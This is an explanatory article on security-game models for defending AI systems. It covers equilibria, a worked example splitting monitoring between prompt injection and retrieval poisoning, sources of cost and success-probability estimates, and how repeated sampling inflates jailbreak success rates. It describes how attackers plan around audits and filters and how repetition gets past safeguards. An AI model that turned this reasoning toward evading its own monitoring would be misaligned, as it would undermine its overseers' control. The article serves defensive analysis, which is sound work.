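# Attack-cost and success-probability estimates in security games for AI systems

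## What a security game is and where its estimates enter

A security game is a game-theoretic model in which a defender allocates limited protection and an attacker responds. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Protection is one such choice, because a guard at the front door does little good if a burglar can see him and walk round to the back. The modeler supplies a list of things worth protecting, the amount of protection available, and numbers for what each side stands to gain or lose. Solving the model gives a way to allocate the protection.

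The best-known uses of security games are physical. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) describes how Los Angeles International Airport used such a model to place checkpoints, the US Coast Guard to patrol ports, and the Federal Air Marshal Service to put marshals on flights. Researchers now apply the same models to AI systems, where the defender might be a company running a chatbot and the attacker somebody trying to make it misbehave. In these games, two of the most important inputs are the probability that an attack succeeds and its cost to the attacker. Both are estimates, often rough, and changing them can change the recommended defence.

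### Players, strategies and equilibria

In the standard form that Xu sets out, the defender has several targets and usually too few resources to cover them all. A pure strategy for the defender is one fixed allocation of those resources, such as patrols at terminals 1 and 4. In a mixed strategy, the defender chooses an allocation at random with set probabilities, so the attacker cannot know in advance which targets will be uncovered. A pure strategy for the attacker is a single target. Xu notes that a dummy target can represent the choice not to attack. The attacker is deterred when that choice is its best response.

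The model assigns each player a payoff for each outcome, equal to that player's gains minus costs. The usual assumption is that payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether it was protected, and that protection helps the defender and hurts the attacker. A defender's mixed strategy can then be summarized by one number per target, the probability that it is protected when attacked. A defender who tosses a coin between guarding targets 1 and 2 and guarding targets 2 and 3 always protects target 2, and protects targets 1 and 3 half the time each.

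A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest utility, given the other player's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and it suits games in which players choose without seeing each other's choice. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution when the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker sees it and plays a best response. The attacker sees the probabilities of the defender's possible actions, perhaps after weeks of watching, but not which action is drawn on a given day.

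Commitment can be worth a good deal. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give a small game to show it, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Row plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Row plays a, because it gives Row 1 more than b whatever Column does. Column's best response is c, so Row gets 1. If Row instead commits publicly to choosing between a and b by a fair coin toss, Column gets an expected 0.5 from either c or d. If Column then picks d, Row gets an expected 2.5, the average of 3 and 2.

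By convention, the field assumes that an attacker with equally good options chooses the one that is best for the defender. A solution that uses this convention is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The worked example below shows why the field makes this seemingly optimistic assumption and what its limits are.

### The attacker's payoff, term by term

Suppose the attacker can come by several routes, and write x for the way the defender has split its protection. The payoff from attacking by route i is

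attacker's payoff = pᵢ(x) × Gᵢ − cᵢ

Here pᵢ(x) is the success probability, the chance that an attack of stated effort achieves the attacker's goal against the stated defence. Gᵢ is the attacker's gain from a success. The attack cost cᵢ covers the money, labour, computing and access an attempt requires, plus the risk of being caught, in the same units as the gain. An attacker who does not attack gets zero. The defender's expected loss from the same attack is pᵢ(x) × Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the damage a success does.

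Recent models use variants of this formula. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) sets the gain to 1, so the attacker's payoff is success probability minus cost. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), the attacker chooses both where to attack and how much effort to spend, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. An attacker in that model who finds a better route also puts more effort into it, so a success probability means little unless it is reported with the effort behind it.

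The defender's knowledge of the terms is uneven.

| Term | What the defender knows |
|---|---|
| Split of protection, x | Everything: it chooses the split |
| Loss from a success, L | A fair amount, from its own accounts and obligations |
| Success probability, p | What its own tests show, for the attacks it thought to try |
| Attacker's gain, G | Only what it can infer |
| Attack cost, c | Only what it can infer |

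Korzhyk and colleagues observe that the defender needs the attacker's payoffs, shown in the bottom rows, to compute its Stackelberg strategy, while the attacker needs only to see that strategy. They add that in practice the defender generally does not know those payoffs exactly. One solution is to assume a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Xu's example of a natural zero-sum game is fare evasion, where the fine and the ticket price pass directly between the two sides. Few attacks fit this assumption, because the attacker spends money and time that never reach the defender, and may value publicity that does the defender little harm.

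Even the effectiveness of the defender's own controls is partly guesswork. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) models security spending as a Stackelberg game and treats control effectiveness as a set of unknown parameters. It cautions that "optimal" means optimal under the assumed values. The same caution applies to every equilibrium below.

### From airports to systems with learned components

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, argue that overseeing an AI system has the structure of a security game because reviewers and computing are scarce and adversaries adapt. They say that a filter that sorts training data into clean and poisoned by a fixed rule encourages attackers to craft samples that fall just below the threshold. Randomised audits are harder to plan around. However, nobody can list every way to attack a language model as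 an airport planner can list every terminal. The model's outputs are open-ended, so exhaustive testing is impossible, and a "target" becomes a category such as prompt injection, which contains many different attacks. Kim and colleagues also find it unclear how to represent weaknesses in tasks that chain several steps together. Unlike an airport's terminals, a model changes with each update, and its attackers change with it, so a success probability that the operator measured in March may not apply to the system in use in June.

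### A worked example

An operator runs a language-model agent, a program in which a language model reads material and acts on it through software tools. The operator divides one unit of monitoring between two routes of attack. Prompt injection (route 1) hides instructions in text the agent will read, so that the model follows the attacker's orders. Poisoning (route 2) plants doctored documents in the store where the agent looks things up. A share x goes to prompt injection and the remaining 1 − x to poisoning. Monitoring multiplies a route's success probability by one minus that route's share. Poisoning would succeed with probability 0.2 if unmonitored, so it succeeds with probability 0.2 × (1 − (1 − x)), or 0.2x. The attacker tries one route or neither. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, and all the numbers are fictional.

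| | Prompt injection (route 1) | Poisoning (route 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability, unmonitored | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Success probability, monitored | 0.4(1 − x) | 0.2x |
| Attacker's gain from a success | 100 | 100 |
| Attack cost | 5 | 2 |
| Operator's loss from a success | 100 | 300 |
| Attacker's payoff | 40(1 − x) − 5 | 20x − 2 |
| Operator's expected loss | 40(1 − x) | 60x |

The share x can also be a probability. An operator who has one perfect checker, and points it at prompt injection with probability x and at poisoning otherwise, faces the same payoffs. With this interpretation, the example is a standard security game.

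*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) describes a general solution method. For each option the attacker has, the method finds the defender's best strategy among those that make that option a best response for the attacker. It then keeps whichever of these strategies is best for the defender. Each search is a linear program, meaning that it minimises or maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The attacker here has three options, so there are three linear programs to solve.

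- Prompt injection is a best response when 40(1 − x) − 5 is at least 20x − 2, which means x is at most 37/60, or 0.617. The operator's loss, 40(1 − x), falls as x rises, so the best choice is x = 0.617, with a loss of 15.3.
- Poisoning is a best response when x is at least 0.617. The loss, 60x, rises with x, so the best choice is again x = 0.617, now with a loss of 37.0.
- Staying away is a best response only if neither attack pays. Prompt injection stops paying at x = 0.875 and above, poisoning at x = 0.1 and below. No split does both. Deterrence would take 1.775 units of monitoring, and the operator has one.

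In equilibrium, the operator sets x = 0.617, which minimizes its expected loss at 15.3, and the attacker takes the prompt-injection route for a payoff of 10.3.

### Why the best split leaves the attacker indifferent

At x = 0.617, the attacker's payoff is the same on both routes. A few other splits show that this is not a coincidence.

| Share x | Payoff, prompt injection | Payoff, poisoning | Attacker's choice | Operator's loss |
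|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | −2.0 | Prompt injection | 40.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | Prompt injection | 20.0 |
| 0.61 | 10.6 | 10.2 | Prompt injection | 15.6 |
| 0.617 | 10.3 | 10.3 | Tied | 15.3 or 37.0 |
| 0.62 | 10.2 | 10.4 | Poisoning | 37.2 |
| 1 | −5.0 | 18.0 | Poisoning | 60.0 |

While the attacker uses prompt injection, each additional hundredth of the monitoring assigned to that attack reduces the operator's loss by 0.4. The operator therefore does best to shift monitoring from poisoning to prompt injection until the attacker is about to switch. If the operator shifts any more, the attacker moves to poisoning, where a success does three times as much damage, and the operator's loss more than doubles.

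In general, the defender's loss is a linear function of the split as long as the attacker's choice stays the same, and a linear function is lowest at an edge of the region where it applies. An edge is either a limit of the defender's resources, such as putting everything on one route, or a split at which the attacker's choice changes.

The equation that gives 0.617 contains only success probabilities, attacker gains and attack costs, all of which the operator has to estimate. The operator's own losses of 100 and 300 affect the split only by determining how the operator would prefer the tie to be broken.

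The attacker is indifferent at x = 0.617, so it need not choose the route that suits the operator. The usual defence of the convention that it does is that the operator can break the tie by changing the split slightly. At x = 0.61 the attacker strictly prefers prompt injection and the operator loses 15.6, about 0.3 more than if the tie went its way. If ties went against the operator, there would be no best split, because its loss could get arbitrarily close to 15.3 as x approached 0.617 but would be 37.0 at 0.617 itself. Korzhyk and colleagues say the convention serves only to make the optimal solution well defined.

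Shading does not always work. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, point out that the defender must be able to reduce coverage of one target without reducing it elsewhere, and that a single resource often covers several targets together, as an air marshal protects every flight on a tour. In one of their examples, with four targets and a single resource, the standard solution predicts a payoff of −1/3 for the defender. The best payoff that a small adjustment can guarantee is about −2/3, while a quite different strategy would guarantee close to −1/2. In randomly generated games with 400 to 800 targets, the share of standard solutions that overstated what the defender could guarantee ranged from 18% to 38% across ten settings. Shading works in the worked example because the operator can divide its monitoring freely. It might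 not work for an operator whose only tool scans for several kinds of attack at once.

Even where shading works, a small error about the attacker can still lead to a large loss. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that for almost all payoffs the leader's best commitment is unique and takes one of two forms. Either it is pure and the follower has a single best response, or it is mixed and the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. The paper calls the mixed case unstable. The worked example is unstable in this sense, since the operator loses 15.3 under one of the attacker's best responses and 37.0 under the other, a difference of 21.7. Stepping back to x = 0.61 helps only against an attacker who calculates precisely, because one who chose poisoning there would give up just 0.4, while the operator would lose 36.6. That choice could be rational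 for an attacker whose costs differ slightly from the operator's estimate.

### When the attacker cannot see the split

All this assumes that the attacker knows x. Xu considers the Stackelberg solution appropriate only when the attacker conducts surveillance and can observe the defender's past behaviour. He prefers Nash equilibrium when the attacker cannot observe the defender, as with plainclothes police, or typically does not try, as with malware. AI systems fall somewhere in between. Kim and colleagues concede that full knowledge of an audit policy is unrealistic, but attackers can often learn parts of it, such as which annotators tend to get a second check. They treat full visibility as a conservative design assumption.

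In a large class of security games, the defender need not choose between a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if the attacker strikes one target, and the defender can always use a resource to cover fewer targets than it could, every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. The defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best available payoff. A Stackelberg strategy must also minimize it, since otherwise the defender could lose less by adding cover to all the attacker's favourite targets at once, without changing which targets the attacker prefers.

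The operator's Nash share is again 0.617, but the attacker behaves differently. For the operator to have no reason to shift monitoring, a little more of it must reduce the expected loss by the same amount on either route. Each unit of monitoring reduces the loss by 40 if the attack is prompt injection and by 60 if it is poisoning, so the attacker must choose prompt injection with probability 0.6 and poisoning with probability 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 15.3 + 0.4 × 37.0 = 24.0. The monitoring is identical and the attacker still earns 10.3. The operator's loss is more than 50% higher than before only because the attacker, who is indifferent between the two routes, no longer breaks the tie in the operator's favour.

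| | Stackelberg | Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of monitoring on prompt injection | 0.617 | 0.617 |
| Attacker's choice | Prompt injection | Prompt injection 0.6, poisoning 0.4 |
| Attacker's payoff | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Operator's expected loss | 15.3 | 24.0 |

Korzhyk and colleagues also model a defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching. A strategy that solves the game both with and without observation remains an equilibrium choice whatever the probability that the attacker is watching. If there is a 50% chance that the attacker sees the split, the operator keeps x at 0.617 and expects to lose 19.7.

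The two solutions agree less dependably outside that class. In experiments with 1,000 random games per setting, Korzhyk and colleagues found that bundled resources alone rarely broke the agreement, generally in under 6% of games. Letting the attacker strike two or three targets at once broke it far more often. The assumption that an attacker strikes only one target is doubtful for AI systems, because somebody who can plant a document can often send a malicious message as well. Suppose the attacker in the example can use both routes together, and that gains, costs and losses add up. The operator's best split then drops from x = 0.617 to x = 0.1, with nearly all the monitoring on poisoning so that poisoning no longer benefits the attacker, and the expected loss rises to 36.

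## Where the numbers in published models come from

The numbers in the worked example are fictional. Using a security game to guide a real defence requires real estimates, and AI systems seldom have records that supply them. Kim and colleagues name payoff estimation as a key challenge in using these games to audit training data. An auditor who can recheck only some of the human-labelled examples needs to know how much harm each corrupted example would do, which means knowing how the finished model would have behaved without it. Kim and colleagues suggest influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for more or less. They expect noise, collusion among annotators and drift in the dataset to make the payoffs harder to estimate.

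Testing a model before release raises a similar difficulty. Coding errors may be common but do little harm, while medical errors are rarer and do far more, so Kim and colleagues want payoffs to reflect the worst failures rather than the average error rate. The modeler would also have to learn how attackers behave from limited jailbreak logs and red-team records, while both the model and its attackers keep changing.

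Some modelers assume values for attack costs and success probabilities, some measure them in their own experiments, and some borrow severity scores from software security. Others ask experts for estimates or have a language model produce them.

### Assumed payoffs

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models jailbreaking, in which a user manipulates prompts to get past a language model's safeguards. The attacker sends prompts, and the defender accepts, rejects or redirects each one. A conversation ends as a jailbreak, a safe interaction or a blocked attempt. A jailbreak gives the attacker +1 and the defender −1, and the other two endings give both players 0.

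These payoffs are easy to work with but leave out a good deal. They set the cost of a prompt to zero, so an attacker who fails a thousand times does no worse than one who never tried. A jailbreak that yields a rude joke counts the same as one that yields something dangerous. The defender gets 0 whether it helps a legitimate user or turns that user away, so refusing every request would achieve the best possible score. Han and Zhu's defence is more selective, but the payoffs don't require it to be.

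Han and Zhu acknowledge that nobody can solve the full game, because the space of possible prompts is unbounded, so they use a local condition. For a prompt that the defender has blocked, they consider the attacker's average success across similar prompts. They call the situation a local equilibrium if that average is no more than a small tolerance ε, and fragile safety if it is high, because the defender was then merely lucky with that one prompt.

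The average success probability is a rather lenient test. Suppose one of 50 similar prompts works and the attacker is equally likely to pick any of them. The average is 0.02, which satisfies a tolerance of 0.05. But prompts have no cost in this game, so an attacker can send all 50 and succeed with the one that works. Han and Zhu present ε as an allowance for imperfect blocking and limited exploration, and its size is another number somebody has to choose.

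This kind of scoring can change the allocation in the worked example. Suppose the operator keeps its success probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 but scores every successful attack as +1 for the attacker and −1 for itself, with no attack costs. The attacker's payoffs become 0.4(1 − x) and 0.2x, which are equal at x = 0.667. The operator predicts a loss of 0.133 on either route, so it has no reason to care which one the attacker picks.

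With the original gains, costs and losses restored, the attacker at x = 0.667 earns 8.3 from prompt injection and 11.3 from poisoning, so it chooses poisoning and the operator loses 40. The operator would lose the same amount if it left prompt injection entirely unmonitored. The best split would have held the loss to 15.3. Dropping the attack costs moved the tie between the two attacks from 0.617 to 0.667, and treating all successes as equally harmful hid how much the operator could lose on the wrong side of it.

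Majumdar and Chavan (2026) make assumptions about testing as well as payoffs in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Their defender spends resources to find weaknesses before an attacker does and to repair them. Before introducing the game, they prove that testing and repair will eventually cover every attack in a finite set. The proof assumes that each round of testing has at least some fixed chance of finding any attack still unresolved, that repairs work, and that later updates do not undo them.

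The result holds even if the fixed chance is tiny, but by Majumdar and Chavan's bound, a chance ten times smaller means about ten times as many rounds for the same confidence. An operator would need an estimate of the chance to know whether "eventually" means next month or next decade. Majumdar and Chavan concede that more varied testing does not establish that such a chance exists, and that the lasting effect of repairs needs separate justification, since further training can disrupt a model's safety behaviour. Their numerical experiments illustrate how the relative costs of attack and defence affect the defender's choices.

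### Success rates from the modelers' own experiments

An experiment can replace an assumed success probability with a measured rate. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* studies vehicles that use federated learning to train a shared classifier without pooling their data. The classifier labels safety messages sent between vehicles as honest or falsified. An attacker who controls some of the vehicles corrupts part of their training data so that the classifier later labels falsified messages with a certain pattern as honest.

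The paper tests this attack on a public dataset of vehicle messages, with 10% of the honest training examples corrupted at each compromised vehicle. It measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds, by counting how often the trained classifier accepted falsified messages that carried the pattern. Without the defence, the rate rose considerably as more vehicles were compromised, but with it the rate stayed low. Accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed in either case. The game uses the rates with and without the defence as its success probabilities.

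The costs have no such basis. The paper leaves the costs of attacking and defending as free parameters and maps which equilibrium holds for each pair of values. The gain from a successful attack is set to 1, so an attack cost of 0.3 is 30% of that gain. A defender who roughly knows both costs can use the map to find the equilibrium that applies, but a defender who does not know the attacker's costs can see only the possible equilibria.

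The paper also compares the areas of these regions as the number of compromised vehicles changes. The areas depend on where the authors set the edges of the rectangular map, so they should not be read as likelihoods. Extending the map towards higher attack costs would enlarge the region where nobody attacks, without making any real attacker less likely to strike. The measured rates are also limited because they come from one attack against one defence, and part of that defence looks for a regularity that this particular attack leaves in the data. The paper includes no caveat about either the rates or the costs.

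### Severity scores used as probabilities or costs

Games about computer network intrusions often use an attack graph, in which nodes are the states or components an attacker can reach and arrows are the possible moves between them. Modelers must give each move a number, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, is a free public source. Some modelers divide the score by ten and treat the result as a success probability. Others derive an attack cost from the part of the score that reflects difficulty and a damage value from the part that reflects harm.

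The trouble with dividing by ten is that the score mixes how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it does. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score for an ordinary flaw is essentially the sum of an ease component and a damage component. Two very different flaws can therefore come out level:

| | Flaw A | Flaw B |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Network access only | Network access, a basic account and unusual conditions |
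| What the attacker gets | A little confidential data | All the confidential data |
| Ease component | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Damage component | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Base score, rounded up | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Dividing by ten gives both flaws a success probability of 0.53, although the formula itself rates flaw A as much easier to exploit. If the modeler then enters the damage separately, the game counts it twice.

Using only the ease component of a CVSS score avoids the double counting but still does not give a probability. The component is calculated from fixed weights for categories such as "low" and "high" complexity, not from counts of attempts and successes. It also stays the same whether or not the defender is watching, while a success probability in a security game has to depend on the defence. The component has no units, so a modeller who uses it as an attack cost must decide how many dollars a point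 is worth before subtracting it from the attacker's gain. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says in its user guide that the score measures severity, not risk.

CVSS can still help rank flaws, if the modeler checks whether the recommended defence stays the same under different ways of converting scores into probabilities. It fits attacks on language models less well because it was designed to rate a particular flaw in a particular product, and prompt injection is not a single flaw.

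### Estimates from experts

Where there are no records and experiments are impractical, the remaining option is to ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for this, based on practice in industries such as nuclear power. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack in which the attacker has help from AI. These are risk models, not games, because nobody in them chooses a best response. But they need success probabilities and losses, as security games do, and the papers document how those numbers were obtained.

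Each model calculates expected annual harm as the product of four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × success probability × damage per success

The success probability is the product of the probabilities of an attack's steps, all of which must succeed. Experts estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one worked. They give separate estimates for different levels of AI ability, each defined by the hardest task an AI system can complete on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems.

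#### How the experts gave their estimates

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, learn what the others think and then revise. Murray and colleagues used a version called IDEA, for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company.

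1. Each expert worked alone and gave four numbers for each factor at each level of AI ability: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They also explained their reasoning.
2. The experts met online to discuss their differences, with skilled forecasters leading the discussion.
3. Each expert then worked alone again and gave a final set of estimates.
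4. The authors fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combined the experts by simulation.

Letting experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, is meant to reduce overconfidence. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of ability. A study like this takes weeks or months, according to the paper. To save effort, it left out steps whose success probability was already at least 85% without AI.

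#### From estimates to a total

The model links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Here the attack steps, the number of attackers and the damage depend on the benchmark result. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for every factor, multiplies them, and repeats this many times to build a distribution of annual harm.

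Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others. Suppose the operator in the worked example asks two experts about prompt injection, which requires the agent to read the planted text and then act on it.

| | Agent reads the text | Agent acts on it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
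| Expert B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Multiplying each expert's estimates for the steps and then averaging the products across experts gives 0.40, the figure in the worked example. Averaging the experts' estimates for each step first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.325. Using 0.325 lowers the operator's equilibrium share of monitoring for prompt injection from 0.617 to 0.562, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

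The width of a range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the paper uses a PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If the most likely damage is 20 and the range runs from 10 to 90, the mean is 30. If another estimator agrees on 20 but gives a range of 15 to 25, the mean is 20, so expected harm is a third lower.

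#### How human and language-model estimates differed

Nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could provide. The study therefore also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and compared its answers with the human ones on the ransomware scenario.

| | Human experts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Benchmark for comparison | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
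| Quantities, such as attackers or damage | Benchmark for comparison | Often lower, by up to 70% |
| Increase in total risk due to AI | Much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
| Disagreement within the group | Greater | Less |
| Effect of a more capable AI system | Total risk always rose | Total risk sometimes fell |

The agreement on probabilities is encouraging for anyone who needs them for a game, but both sets of estimates are guesses. Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts might be far from the truth. Probabilities also leave less room for disagreement because they cannot exceed 1. The five simulated experts may have disagreed less simply because one model generated all their estimates, which makes them less varied than estimates from five people.

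The human experts' estimates also had problems. One check was whether each expert's ranges widened as their estimates moved away from the group average, since someone far from the group's view should probably be less certain. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability.

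In seven of the nine scenarios, modeled risk was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Expected risk fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against a large company. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But the authors found that it had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean, as the PERT example shows. At least part of the apparent drop in risk therefore came from the change in error ranges rather than from an effect of AI.

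#### Which factors contributed most to the uncertainty

The study measured how far the distribution of total risk shifted when each of the four factors was fixed in turn. No single factor explained the spread, and the study concludes that all four contributed similarly. Better measurements of success probability would therefore leave much of the uncertainty about total harm in place. This result depends heavily on the language model, which supplied the estimates for the eight scenarios that the human experts did not cover.

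A security game could take the success probabilities and the damage from such a study. The other two factors, the number of attackers and the frequency of their attempts, are inputs to a risk model, whereas in a game the decision to attack follows from the attacker's gain and cost. Gain and cost are harder to get from this work. Murray and colleagues say their methodology emphasizes the likelihood of each step more than its cost. Criminals do not publish their operating costs, and what they reveal about their attacks mostly concerns the successful ones.

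The authors recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and present them as a starting point that other experts can dispute. They also note that the models focus much more on how attackers use AI than on how defenders might respond.

### Attack graphs drawn by language models

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) also use a language model to define the structure of the game, which people did in the models described so far. Their system builds on Cut-the-Rope, a security game in which an attacker moves along an attack graph towards a target and a defender chooses where to inspect. Human experts draw the graph and supply the probabilities in the original version, but here a language model draws the graph from the log of an automated security test. A program then solves for a Nash equilibrium and sends a summary of the result to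 the agent running the test.

Generating the graphs with a language model is attractive because it is fast. The model produced each graph in under a minute for less than a dollar, while a human expert took 30 to 90 minutes at an estimated cost of $22.50 to $67.50. Solving the game took a few milliseconds.

Instead of estimating probabilities, the system gives each move an effort score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of three components, based on how many messages, how many tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes) and how much computing cost separate the move from the next vulnerability in the log. The message component is

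1 − (m − 1) / (J − 1)

where m is the number of messages to the vulnerability and J is the number in the whole log. The paper describes the direction of the score both ways, in one place saying that higher means more effort and in another that it means less. The formula supports the second reading, since a vulnerability one message away scores 1.

This score has the same problem as CVSS, and it also depends on the length of the log. A vulnerability 51 messages away scores 0.5 in a log of 101 messages and 0.9 in a log of 501, though the attacker's task may be identical and the longer log may only contain more unrelated activity. The program still reports its solution as a success probability. In one illustrative graph, the defender puts about 67% of its inspections on one node and 33% on another, and the attacker succeeds with probability 3.53%. That figure is precise as a solution of the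 game, but it is little guide to how often a real attacker would succeed.

One study had five language models draw graphs from the logs of five security exercises, then compared the results with graphs drawn by human experts. The models often drew different graphs for the same exercise.

| Exercise | Nodes, language models | Nodes, human | Vulnerable nodes, language models | Vulnerable nodes, human |
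|---|---|---|---|---|
| kolesa.kz | 4 to 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| mercadolibre.com | 6 to 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| pornbox.com | 8 to 9 | 8 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| hm.com | 9 to 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| media.guilded.gg | 10 to 14 | 14 | 2 to 4 | 2 |

Overall, according to the paper, the language models found 70% to 90% of the key nodes that human experts found. Some of the differences are matters of taste, such as whether to merge two similar steps, but others are errors. In the mercadolibre.com exercise, one model marked the right component as vulnerable but failed to identify the flaw. In the media.guilded.gg exercise, another model labelled parts of the final report as vulnerabilities.

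The graph determines what each player can do, so different graphs can produce different equilibria. The defender can inspect only nodes that the graph does not mark as vulnerable, so wrongly marking a node as vulnerable removes one of the defender's options. If the graph contains only one route for the attacker, the program reports a success probability of zero. A language model that merges two routes into one could therefore change a positive probability to zero even though the system under attack has not changed. The authors also cap the number of nodes according to the length of the log, and acknowledge that the same language model draws a different graph each time it runs.

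To test whether the output was useful, they had an agent attempt a practice intrusion. It succeeded in 2 of 15 runs without guidance, in 3 of 15 when a fixed template turned the equilibrium into advice, and in 6 of 14 when a language model wrote the advice. The paper's headline comparison, 20.0% against 42.9%, is between the two kinds of advice. The language model's improvement over no guidance is larger, at 29.6 percentage points, but the samples are small and Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11 for that difference. Even a firm result would show only that the advice helps an agent carry out an intrusion, not that 3.53% or any other equilibrium value is the right number to put in a defender's budget.

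### Inputs and caveats compared

| Model | Input | Source of the input | Stated caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Zhu | Payoffs of +1, 0 and −1 | Assumed | The full game is intractable, so the solution is local |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Chance that testing finds each unresolved attack | Assumed | Varied testing does not establish that the chance exists |
| *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* | Success probabilities | The authors' own experiments | None |
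| Same game | Costs of attack and defence | Left open across a range | None |
| Attack-graph games that use CVSS | Probabilities, costs or damage | Published severity scores | CVSS's maintainer says the score measures severity, not risk |
| Murray and colleagues | Number of attackers, attempts, success probabilities and damage | Historical data for the baseline; nine experts for one scenario and a language model for the rest | The exact numbers are not ready for use in decisions |
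| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | The attack graph and its effort scores | A language model that reads test logs, and a formula | Graphs vary between runs and can omit or invent steps |

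## How success probabilities are measured and how they mislead

To measure a success probability rather than assume one, an operator has to run an experiment. Suppose the operator in the worked example writes 50 documents containing hidden instructions and gives each one to the unmonitored agent once. A language model reads the transcripts and judges whether the agent obeyed. It finds that the agent obeyed in 20 of them, so the attack success rate is 0.4, the figure in the worked example. A similar test of poisoning gives 10 successes out of 50, or 0.2.

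Both figures could still be wrong as estimates for the game. Real attackers may try more than once or write better attacks than the operator did. The judge may misread some transcripts, and 50 cases is a small sample.

### One attempt or several hundred

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the tester should define first. The definition covers the attacker's goals and resources, what counts as success, and how several attempts at one goal combine into a single result. They found that published studies often leave the definition ambiguous.

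Their main example is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, scored 0.89. An existing method, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request, scored 0.31. But the new method sampled 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for judging. The existing method got one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

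1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 0.98

The same attack could therefore score 0.01 or 0.98, depending on how many attempts it gets. The new method may still be better, but this comparison doesn't show that it is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given the existing method 392 attempts and counted the best one.

They then tested repetition without any jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a high temperature, which makes the output more random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original benchmark had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The judges were different, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but repeating a request is clearly a strong attack even without a jailbreak.

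The number of attempts allowed can also change which attack ranks higher. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna. One rewrites the request repeatedly, and the other wraps it in nested fiction. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for the fiction attack, when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fiction attack only one. With at most five responses each, the fiction attack had a success rate of 66%, against 16% for the rewriting attack. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point in the second test, down from five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

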